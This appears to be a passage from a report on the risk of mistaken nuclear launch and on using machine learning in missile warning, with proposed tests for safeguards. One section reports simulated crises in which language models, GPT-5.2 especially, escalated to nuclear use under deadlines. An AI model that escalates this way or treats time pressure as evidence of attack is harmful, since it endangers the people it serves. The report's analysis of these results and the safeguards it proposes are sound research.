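Because most of these inputs are ranges, Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from them. They did this for two assumptions about calm periods.

| Assumption | Mean yearly probability | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm times or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
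| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the first range is 350 times its lower end, and the upper end of the second is 5,000 times its lower end. Terrorism contributed little. In the first version, it produced a median of 0.0006 false warnings a year at the presidential level, compared with 0.01 from the ordinary kinds of false alarm.

### Which assumptions produce the numbers

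Barrett and colleagues found that the results were most sensitive to decision times, the number of serious alarms, whether an apparent attack came from silos or submarines, and the chance that leaders would launch. Decision time alone has a large effect. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each trusted the other to do so, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, it would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%.

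In calm periods, the false-alarm rate has little effect on the model's estimate of risk. No US warning is known to have reached the presidential conference, so the model estimates the chance of that step from the number of serious alarms that have stopped short of it. After n such alarms, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), so fewer alarms mean a higher estimated chance that each one will reach the president. In a rough calculation with average inputs, the two countries together have about 1.7 serious alarms a year, or 63 in the 37 years that the model covers, so the chance of the next one reaching the president is about 1 in 65. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by the one-in-three chance of a launch gives a risk of about 0.9% a year. With half as many alarms, the answer would still be nearly 0.9%. The estimate depends mostly on how long the world has gone without a mistaken launch and on the guess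 about what a leader would do. Barrett and colleagues report that a significant risk may remain even if false alarms have become rarer since the Cold War, but this finding is partly a product of their method.

The crisis branch's risk of 1% a year implies a much higher risk per crisis. With average inputs, a crisis occurs in about 2.7% of years and lasts about three weeks. If crises account for a yearly risk of 1%, more than a third of them would end in a mistaken launch. Because the published figures are rounded, the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a little over half. The world has had one crisis of the kind the model assumes, in 1962, and it ended without a launch. That single case is too little evidence to refute such a figure, and it doesn't support it either.

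The credibility of the estimates depends most on the guess about leaders. Giving every probability from 0 to 1 equal weight implies that a president in a crisis is as likely as not to launch on a false warning. If the true chance were 1 in 100, in calm and in crisis alike, the mean estimate would fall from 2% a year to about 0.05%. The figure for calm periods rests on one case, the Norwegian rocket, and Barrett himself later noted that the available evidence does not clearly show that Russia's top leaders ever thought it was a submarine missile. Dropping the case would raise the assumed chance of a launch in calm periods from a third to a half, because the method would lose its only example of restraint. The estimates deserve caution because the calculated risk would rise if the incident turned out to be less dangerous than believed.

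### Can anyone estimate such a probability?

Barrett and colleagues expect some of their inputs to be too high, including those with uniform distributions, the crisis rate (which comes mainly from the Cold War) and the survey figures for nuclear terrorism. But the tree leaves out many ways things could go wrong, so the total could be too low. Their alarm counts were 30 years old when they wrote. They assumed that Russian procedures resemble American ones and that alarms arrive at random, unrelated to crises or to each other. The last assumption is doubtful, since tension changes what crews look for and alerts strain equipment. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on particular values.

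They also checked the model against history. With no mistaken launch in 37 years, the usual statistical test rules out a yearly probability above about 8%. Their estimates pass this test, but so would almost any others. The chance of 37 years without a mistaken launch would be 47% if the true risk were 2% a year and 99% if it were 0.02%, so the record is not enough to tell these risks apart.

The engineer Martin Hellman, whose estimate of crisis frequency the model uses, identifies a more basic problem. Risk analysis of this kind works well for a cooling pump, which either runs or has failed. It is harder to apply to crises, because they vary in severity, it is often hard to tell which of two was worse, and much depends on human behavior. Hellman still thinks an estimate good to a factor of 10 or 100 is useful, because it could distinguish a yearly risk near 1% from one of 1 in 100 million,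 which would justify very different policies. His own estimate for the failure of deterrence from all causes was on the order of 1% a year. That is close to the median from Barrett and colleagues, but the agreement is only weak evidence for either estimate, because theirs covers only one route to war and uses his crisis rate.

The model is more reliable for comparing changes than for measuring the risk, since an error in the estimated chance of a launch affects both sides of a comparison. But it includes no real attacks and counts only one kind of mistake, so a warning system that dismissed every alarm would score perfectly. Barrett and colleagues say that anyone recommending either of the measures they modelled should first examine its effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

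## Using machine learning to filter and combine warning data

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of using rules that a programmer writes by hand. In missile warning, such a program might distinguish missiles from other sources of heat, detect a failing sensor, or merge satellite and radar data into one assessment. The tools described here affect what crews and commanders see before anyone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, but none of them makes that decision.

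### In use, in development and proposed

One US system in service reportedly uses machine learning. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing infrared satellite data, part of a programme called FORGE. SciTec (2025), the company that developed the software, claims to have put "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says this makes the system more sensitive, allowing it to detect stealthier missiles sooner and track them longer. Space Operations Command confirms the date and describes gains in speed and accuracy, but its announcement does not mention AI. Neither organisation explains which steps use machine learning or how often those steps go wrong.

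C4ISRNET's *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) describes a second tool, which the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing to weed out false missile tracks. The software compares a track's speed, shape and altitude with profiles of real missiles. If the track doesn't fit, the software marks it as probably false but still shows it to an operator, who decides. Northrop hoped to deliver the software in early 2025, and Reim's Aviation Week report, *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gave 2025 as the planned start of operational use. There seems to have been no public confirmation since then that crews are using it. FORGE may have absorbed it or made it unnecessary, or it may have entered service without an announcement.

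The most ambitious tool, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", is only a proposal. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, was asking companies for it, with replies due on 24 September. According to Military Times, the software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports, then produce alerts with confidence scores. DIU wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

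The request allows three levels of automation. With an analyst in the loop, a person normally has to approve each step. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. In an automated workflow, other machines receive the alerts directly and act on them. Military Times presents the project mainly as a response to the pressures of missile defence, where crews have seconds to allocate scarce interceptors. Automation could therefore mean aiming an interceptor or redirecting a sensor. The request does not concern authority over nuclear weapons.

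Saving three seconds could decide whether an interceptor hits, but it is less than 1% of the time for a president with seven minutes to deliberate. The rule is also hardest to meet when it matters most. DIU expects 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, or roughly three to four hours of normal traffic. Reporting only the average delay in a trial could hide a long delay during an attack.

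Outsiders cannot easily tell how far AI has spread through the rest of the US nuclear system. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts and commanders' statements that AI is increasingly entering systems meant to predict a launch. Both could be right, because software for general intelligence work can influence a nuclear warning even if no one classifies the software as nuclear.

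### The case for these tools

According to Reim, the US infrared satellites produce about 1,200 false alarms for each real launch. Most are tracks that crews dismiss at the ground station before any warning reaches a commander. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each would need ten hours to check them all. The 80% reduction that Northrop claims would leave 240, which would take two hours. A Northrop director told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors generate more false tracks, so the problem is growing.

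A good filter can also reduce missed attacks. In the earlier example of a faint missile, a detection threshold of 2 let through 2.3% of background readings and missed 16% of missiles. A filter that removed 80% of those false signals and no missiles would cut the 2.3% to about 0.46%. Raising the threshold enough to get the same reduction without a filter would increase the share of missiles missed from 16% to about 35%.

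Software can also monitor the sensors themselves. A program trained on a radar's normal pattern of noise and echoes could report when the pattern changes, even if the screen looks quiet. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of an unnoticed radar failure meant that an empty screen lowered the probability of attack in a crisis from 50% only to about 13%. If monitoring caught nine in ten such failures, the same empty screen would lower it to about 6%. Some monitoring doesn't need machine learning. In June 1980, a simple program comparing the missile counts on the displays with the counts from the sensors would have found a mismatch immediately.

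Comparing a detected rocket with known launches could help when the rocket is real. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 flew to a planned timetable. Within two minutes of launch, software with that timetable could have checked whether the flight matched it. But the software would still have needed the launch notification, which failed to reach the right people.

In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposes software that would give frightened leaders reasons why an apparent attack might not be happening. He sees more value in this than in using AI to improve the speed and quality of US warning, where he expects only small gains because computers already process the data quickly. People such as Petrov have questioned alarms on instinct. Sankaran would train the software on past false alarms so that leaders would not have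 to depend on having someone like Petrov.

A program that looks for innocent explanations of a warning would counter the pressure to agree with the sensors, but its explanations are evidence against an attack only if it finds them less often for real attacks than for false alarms. Suppose it finds one for 95% of false alarms and 90% of real attacks. Finding one in a crisis would then lower the probability of attack from 50% to about 49%. If it found one for only 5% of real attacks, the probability would fall to about 5%, as much as an empty radar screen can achieve. To be that useful, it would need to find facts that officers can check, such as a scheduled launch or a fault in a data link. Past false alarms alone cannot establish how often it would find an innocent explanation for a real attack.

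### What can go wrong, and how a test would reveal it

Satellites have recorded many short-range missiles in recent wars and regular test flights of long-range ones, but never a nuclear attack, so developers have to simulate one. A program may then learn features of the simulator, such as unusually clean tracks, instead of features of an attack. It might also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Software trained on test scenarios would probably have classified the false attack of November 1979 as real with high confidence, because the data came from a test scenario.

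Developers can test whether a program has learned patterns specific to its simulator by training it on one simulator and trying it on another built by a separate team. A sharp fall in accuracy shows that it has. They can also send an exercise scenario through a live channel to see whether the program detects that the data did not come from a sensor.

Weapons analysts have debated whether AI could find mobile missile launchers, for which training images are similarly scarce. War on the Rocks' *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019) argues against sceptics that AI works within a larger military system, which can compensate for some of its weaknesses. Missile warning has the same protection if crews can still consult a radar or another command post that doesn't rely on the program.

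**Inputs unlike the training data.** Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) lists the difference between peacetime and crisis data among the key challenges to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A war may bring jamming, lost satellites, burning cities and hundreds of launches in a day. An enemy may also fire a missile that no sensor has recorded before. Northrop's director accepted that developers must add new weapons to the training data, so the software will have no profile of a new weapon until they do.

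The danger is easy to underestimate because the software's "false" label can be much stronger evidence than its "real" label. Suppose Northrop's filter examined the satellite track behind the crisis alarm. If it wrongly rejects 1% of familiar missiles and correctly rejects 80% of false tracks, a rejection would lower the probability of attack from 50% to about 1%. But if an attack would use an unfamiliar type of missile, and the filter wrongly rejects half of those, the probability after a rejection would be about 38%. An operator who saw the same label in both cases could not tell which probability applied.

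Developers often divide their recordings at random into training and test sets, which can hide failures on unfamiliar data. Tracks from one launch may end up in both sets, so the program is tested on data very similar to its training data. A better test withholds all recordings from one missile type, satellite or war from training. Testers should also check whether the program can report that an input is unfamiliar, instead of having to label it "missile" or "not a missile".

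The published 80% reduction in false tracks is not enough to judge the software, because a filter that rejected every track would remove 100% of the false ones. The share of real missiles the software rejects matters as much, and neither C4ISRNET nor Reim gives that figure. Northrop's director said only that the software was designed to avoid rejecting real missiles. If the display hides a rejected track, operators also get no alarm for it.

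**Misleading confidence scores.** A score is well calibrated if events that receive 90% turn out to be real nine times in ten. Calibration depends on how common real events are, so a score can be accurate in development and badly wrong in service. Suppose half the examples in a training set are attacks, and the program gives a new reading a score of 99%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. With the crisis prior used earlier, the true probability of attack is about 1%, and on a calm day it is about 0.001%.

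DIU's confidence scores could also mislead users who are unsure what the scores refer to. A program might correctly identify an object as a rocket, with 99% confidence, when the rocket is carrying a weather instrument. Users therefore have to be told whether the score refers to the object being a rocket, a threat to the country or part of an attack.

Testers can check a program's calibration by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many in each group were correct. If ten of 100 alerts with a score of 99% were false, its scores are too high. Testers can do this for short-range missiles, which militaries detect often, but not for nuclear attacks, so any stated probability of a nuclear attack depends on an assumed prior. It would be more honest to report a likelihood ratio, which doesn't require a prior, although a commander would need training to use it.

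Random testing can understate the risk from an adversary who chooses the inputs. A flaw that affects one input in 10,000 might look harmless, but an adversary who discovers it can use that input every time, perhaps to hide a launch or fake one. DIU's wide range of sources gives an adversary more ways to do this, since fabricating a video or planting a false report is easier than faking the heat of a missile. In a Foreign Affairs essay, Erin Dumbacher warns that a deepfake could convince a leader that a first strike was coming (summarised in Bulgarian in Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*). She wants people to keep control of early warning until engineers have solved such problems.

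Accuracy on ordinary data is almost no evidence of how well a machine learning program resists deliberate deception. The useful test is to give a skilled team full knowledge of the program and have them try to cause a false alarm and to hide a missile. The results should include how much time and access the team needed, because a weakness that takes a year of inside access to exploit is less urgent than one that takes an afternoon.

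If one program interprets both satellite and radar data, a flaw in it can become a common-cause failure and undo the benefit of dual phenomenology. DIU's proposal would combine the two kinds of data. Space Systems Command also plans for FORGE to take in data from the large ground radars as well as from satellites.

Combining satellite and radar data helps because a satellite can direct a radar to the right part of the sky. But it causes a problem if the satellite's report also makes the program more likely to find something in the radar data. If that raised the radar's false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the probability of attack given alarms from both on a calm day would fall from 91% to 9%, though the display might still show two confirmations.

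When a program assesses both satellite and radar data, the satellite data may influence its radar assessment. Testers can check for this by replacing the satellite data with a recording from a quiet period and leaving the radar data unchanged. If the radar assessment changes, it depends on the satellite data. Using two separate programs doesn't guarantee independence either, because they may have learned from the same examples. If each is wrong in 1% of cases, independent programs should both be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. If both are wrong in 50 of those cases, the second program repeats about half of the first one's errors and is a much weaker check than it appears.

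### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some of the strongest recent fears about AI and nuclear war come from experiments with language models, which produce text and differ greatly from software that sorts heat tracks. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne assigned them values that the models did not see, such as 450 for the first battlefield use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war.

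Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not. The deadline made the largest difference to GPT-5.2. Its median peak level rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended appearances and in all of those with a deadline, and its wins against other models rose from none of four to six of eight. Claude escalated to about 850 in both conditions. Payne argues that a losing model has little reason to hold back under a deadline, because defeat on the final turn is permanent. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias its assessments towards the worst case.

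Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. An online critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that each nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of a random accident, which could only increase the level of violence. These accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Payne therefore overstates his case when he writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach that level. But the actions it chose in those two games, at 725 and 950, were still far above its usual level without a deadline.

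The critique also objects to news reports that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. In Payne's paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or gestures. Actual use was still common, with each model using nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its appearances.

The games are weak evidence about warning software because they tested a different task. The models chose actions in a contest they could win by escalating, and did not have to judge whether a satellite reading was real. A program that classifies heat tracks is not competing for territory. The games' deadline set when play ended, not how long the models had to check a warning. No people played the same games, so the results cannot show whether human leaders would have been more restrained.

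If staff ask a language model to summarise a warning or recommend a response, testers should give it identical evidence several times and change only the time limit. If the model rates an attack as more likely when the time limit is shorter, it is treating urgency as evidence of an attack.

### What the pledges of human control cover

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is valuable because it rules out a machine that could launch on its own and turn a sensor error directly into a war. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, describes the agreement as only a starting point. It does not bind the other nuclear-armed states, including Russia, and Chatham House suggests extending it to all of them.

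The 2024 statement mostly doesn't cover missile warning. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, lists five functions of nuclear command: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, carrying out decisions and managing the forces. The statement concerns decision-making, while early warning belongs to monitoring. A state could let software detect the missiles, combine the data, calculate the confidence score and write the president's briefing, and still keep the pledge as long as a person gave the order. Lin also asks what "in the loop" means and what follows from how the president is informed.

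US law has a similar gap. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The act mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. It does not mention early-warning sensors or the assessment of their data.

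The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Informing the president could well include missile warning. But the review did not specify which actions are critical, or whether it is enough for a person to watch a screen after software has removed most of the tracks. Northrop's design, as its director described it, would probably meet the promise because an operator sees the rejected tracks. The kind of automated workflow DIU allows might not meet it if the workflow fed into nuclear warning.

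### Would better data make nuclear war less likely?

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) doubt that keeping a person in charge is enough. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, they argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching anything or recommending a strike, because it can overwhelm leaders with information that they already struggle to judge. Even accurate information may have this effect. In their example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official treats the movement as a possible sign of preparation.

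Slovic and Lin cite a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. In one group, 31.6% supported ending the war with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. In another, 27.6% supported a strike that would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

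The experiment is good evidence that people can judge badly even with accurate figures, and that the list of options affects their choice. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because the participants knew the facts and were deciding whether to strike first, and about presidents, who have advisers and more at stake. Slovic and Lin's claim that AI will make such errors worse is plausible, but the experiment did not test it because it did not involve AI.

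People who expect AI to improve safety base their case on the same human weaknesses. Sankaran wants software to help leaders doubt an alarm, and the critique of Payne's games suggests giving an AI system the power to veto an escalation but never to start one. The veto would need very strong protection, because an attacker who could trigger it would prevent retaliation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* blames people. Slovic and Lin would agree with much of that, but they disagree with the optimists about how software affects human judgement.

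The risk from false alarms is roughly the number that reach a leader multiplied by the chance that the leader acts on each one. If software removed 80% of those alarms, leaders would have to become five times as likely to act on each remaining one to cancel the benefit. In Tao's experiment, an AI assessment that had been right four times made participants about 3.6 times as likely to launch. On those figures, the software would still reduce the risk, though not by a large amount.

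Cutting false tracks by 80% would probably not cut the alarms that reach leaders by 80%, because crews already dismiss almost all false tracks. A filter would not have stopped the US alarms caused by test data and a faulty chip, because those errors arose after the sensors. It might also have let through the real objects behind the alarms of October 1979 and March 1980. If a filter prevented only a tenth of the serious alarms, and leaders became 11% more likely to believe the rest, the two effects would cancel out.

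## Safeguards and how to test them

The Patriot incidents of 2003 showed that a human confirmation step can be in place and still give no protection. Anyone judging a warning system therefore needs to know which fault each safeguard addresses, what evidence supports it, how much delay or risk of missed attacks it adds, and how a test could show that it is failing.

### The crew and its display

People who see the machine's verdict first tend to reason from it, so one remedy is for crews to record their own judgement before the verdict appears. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that search software for security flaws, cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI system if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality,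 or make people stick to a mistaken first view. The method also doesn't remove the bias, since everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment answered before getting advice and some still deferred to it too much.

The software could show a warning crew the tracks at once but hold back its confidence score for 20 seconds while the crew records its own judgement. Blair's timetable gives crews about three minutes to assess a warning, so the delay would take up part of that time. The crew's judgement would not be entirely independent of the machine, because its alarm is the reason they are looking. To test the safeguard, an examiner can attach wrong scores to simulated tracks. If crews who record a judgement first end up wrong as often as crews who do not, the safeguard is failing.

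Access to the sensors' own data protects against faults between the sensor and the screen. It is the crew safeguard with the best evidence behind it, because checking that data exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. It helps much less when sunlight causes a false reading in the sensor itself. Even "raw" data may be heavily filtered. The US satellites that Forden and colleagues examined sent only about half a percent of their infrared data to the ground. Russian satellites apparently sent nearly everything, which gave analysts a detailed record of natural backgrounds.

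Crews must also be able to read the sensor data quickly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites research suggesting that difficulty in checking a machine's output may contribute to automation bias. A screen of unprocessed numbers could pass an inspection without helping the crew. An examiner can test this by adding a false track to an exercise display but not to the sensor data, then timing how long the crew takes to notice the mismatch. In 1979 officers noticed such a mismatch within about a minute. A crew that takes four minutes will notice it too late for its first report.

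A display can also show how uncertain its verdict is and which sensors the verdict is based on. This takes almost no time and could keep operators from counting the same sensor data twice, but the evidence on whether such information helps is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations of an AI system's output can make people rely on it too much, but that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cites 2021 research finding that explanations can change how much people rely on the machine without necessarily making the two perform better together.

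Warnings on a display are also easy to ignore. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the driver-assistance alerts more prominent. Kahn and colleagues report that the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later and that the update's effect was still unclear. To test a warning display, an examiner could show crews two screens that differ only in the line naming the sources. One lists a satellite and a radar, and the other lists the same satellite reporting through two command centers. If crews are equally confident in both, the line isn't affecting their judgment. Putting the same caution on every alert would be harmful, because crews would learn either to skip the cautions or to discount real attacks.

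Commanders could assign a named officer to argue that each alarm is false, so that someone looks for evidence against it. The closest evidence for this safeguard comes from work on "counter-explanations", which give users reasons why an AI system may be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which these reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations. But those were messages to a user, whereas the officer may have to contradict a superior within seconds. A persuasive officer could also talk the crew out of a true warning. Drills should therefore include simulated real attacks as well as false alarms. If the crew's confidence falls as much in the simulated attacks as in the false alarms, the officer is failing. The officer is most useful when offering a fact that others can check, such as a software test in progress.

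### Do training and accountability work?

Training has a mixed record. In the 2000 crew experiments by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer diagnosing faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked the computer more thoroughly, but not enough to remove the risk.

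Accountability also helps only sometimes. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer errors of automation bias if they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study of professional pilots, however, it made no difference whether the experimenters held pilots accountable, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

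Expertise may matter more than either. Of the studies that the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Warning crews resemble the experts in most respects, but no crew has seen a nuclear attack, whereas a doctor regularly sees the disease in question.

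Drills with planted errors are therefore worth running, and they should include errors of omission, since lectures did not reduce those. For example, an examiner can put missiles in the simulated sensor data but no warning on the main display. Passing a few drills proves little, because a crew that catches 20 planted errors out of 20 could still miss up to about 14% of them in the long run, at 95% confidence. If every drill contains an error, crews will learn to dismiss alarms, so some drills have to simulate attacks that the system reports correctly. Drills also create a hazard, because exercise data can get into the live warning system.

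### Keeping one fault from reaching every screen

Separate processing chains for satellites and radars prevent one computer fault from producing two apparent confirmations. The US alarms of 1979 and 1980 are again good evidence for separating them. Separate chains require duplicate equipment and staff, and a satellite may take longer to direct a radar to the right part of the sky. The two chains can still share a clock, power supply or software library that nobody has listed. Engineers can look for such links by switching off or corrupting one component at a time in a test copy of the system and treating any component that changes both displays as a possible common cause.

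Keeping exercise data strictly separate addresses the 1979 fault. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate site, but the errors of March 1980 came from a radar and a satellite ground station, so separation at headquarters is not enough. US rules also control changes to the system. Hayes describes an office in Strategic Command that enforces these rules through configuration control boards, so that no one can quietly connect a new program to the live network.

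Separation costs money and makes training less realistic, because crews practise on equipment that may differ from the live system. It should not cause missed attacks, and it removes one reason to dismiss a true alarm as an exercise. An obvious test is to send a harmless exercise message towards the live system and confirm that the system rejects it. Examiners should repeat this with the exercise label removed, since a filter that checks only labels would let unlabelled data through.

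The difficulty of designing health checks for communication links is easy to underestimate. The message that NORAD used to test its lines in 1980 had the format of an attack report, so when a faulty chip inserted twos into it, it became a false warning of an attack. A checksum, a number calculated from a message's contents, can let the receiver detect corruption on the way. But it would have missed this error if NORAD's equipment had calculated it after the chip inserted the twos.

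A better check would have been for each command post to send the missile counts it received back to NORAD for comparison. A failed check could cut off a real warning. If a check fails, the display should state that the link is down, because a row of zeros would look like a report of no missiles. Engineers can test the check by corrupting messages at each stage, including before they are assembled, and counting how many reach a screen without being marked as corrupt.

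### Independent fail-safe reviews

The main argument for bringing in outsiders is that the people who run a system may share its designers' assumptions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes periodic, comprehensive reviews that look for weaknesses that could allow a nuclear weapon to be used by accident or without authority. Its examples of fail-safe measures are coded locks, safety switches and the two-person rule. None of these would stop a president from giving a valid order because of a false warning, so a reader needs to check whether a review covered the warning system.

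*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that the United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador, conducted one from 1990 to 1992. The only concrete result Berghofer could identify was that the Navy added coded control devices to its Trident missiles in the late 1990s. These devices guard against unauthorised launch but do not address false alarms.

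Congress required another review in its defence act for 2022. This one was supposed to cover early warning, since the Pentagon's description of its scope, quoted in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, includes "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems". The Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet been briefed, but the Initiative is probably right, since it had worked with Congress to obtain the review and states the briefing as a fact. Neither describes any findings, so the public does not know whether the review made the warning system safer.

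In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for a new generation of AI-informed reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Reviewers could previously assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. The article argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions, and that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments. These arguments are a good reason to change what reviewers look for, but they are not evidence that the reviews work.

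Reviews need no treaty, which makes them politically easier than most safeguards. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) calls global fail-safe the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear blunders, though secrecy makes that hard to confirm. In February 2026, five organisations published the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), which asked all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, including those against false warning. It suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorse the idea at that spring's treaty conference. The conference ended without an agreed document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

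Governments can disclose some information without giving away secrets. France sets out its nuclear controls in its defence code and reports on them to parliament, while Britain's audit group works almost entirely in secret. A review takes no time during a crisis and causes missed attacks only if its recommendations make confirmation too strict. Officials can test the reviewers by hiding known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the reviewers find. More simply, legislators with access can ask for a list of what changed because of the last review.

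### Launch notices, hotlines and shared data

Advance notice of rocket launches helps with false alarms that better sensors cannot prevent, because the rockets are real. Giving notice takes almost no time, although an attacker could use a false notice to disguise an attack. In 1995, notice of a Norwegian rocket launch went out but did not reach the people who needed it. A test therefore has to cover the whole route from the sender to the officers on duty in the receiving country. Before a scheduled launch, an examiner can telephone those officers and ask what they expect to see.

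New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Its expiry did not end the older agreement on launch notices. As far as public statements show, the main arrangements stand as follows.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement, 1988 | At least 24 hours' notice of ICBM and submarine missile launches | No expiry date; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending notices |
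| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Notice of ballistic missile and space launches; not legally binding | Continues, but China and Pakistan have stayed outside |
| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests, but not cruise missile tests | Unclear; in April 2025 Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all agreements with India |
| Russia-China agreement, 2009 | Notice of ballistic missile and space launches | Extended in 2020 for ten years |
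| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | Direct link between the leaderships | Uncertain; the Kremlin said in November 2024 that the presidents' line existed but was not in use |
| US-Russian center for sharing warning data | Officers of both countries comparing data in one room | Never opened |

The United States and China have no comparable launch notification agreement. China warned several governments before its 2024 missile test in the Pacific, but it did so voluntarily, and a voluntary warning is easier to drop in a crisis than a required one. Perry World House notes that China tested another missile there in July 2026.

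Hotlines help only if governments use them. In 2022 India took two days to explain its accidental missile launch, but in May 2025 senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed by telephone to stop fighting. The equipment was available both times. Operators have long sent hourly test messages between Washington and Moscow, but these check only that the line works. A better test would measure how long a duty officer needs to get an answer from someone with the authority to give one. An answer that takes 20 minutes would come too late to help during a missile's flight.

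The joint warning center would have let Russian and American officers see each other's displays. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced the idea in September 1998, and the two countries ran a temporary version over the New Year of 2000, when they feared computer failures. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to build a permanent center in Moscow. The governments then could not agree on who would be legally liable or whether Russia could tax the equipment, and disputes over missile defence left little political will for the project. Even before these disagreements, Forden and colleagues found that Russians suspected the United States of wanting to study Russia's weaknesses without fixing them.

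The center would have been most useful for a rocket launched by a third country, since neither side would have had a reason to lie. It would have been much less useful against a suspected American attack, because an attacker could send Russia data showing no launch. Years of accurate reports would not rule this out, since the attacker would need to lie only once. Officers could compare reports of other countries' launches to catch careless or selective sharing, but these comparisons could not show whether a country would send false data during an attack.

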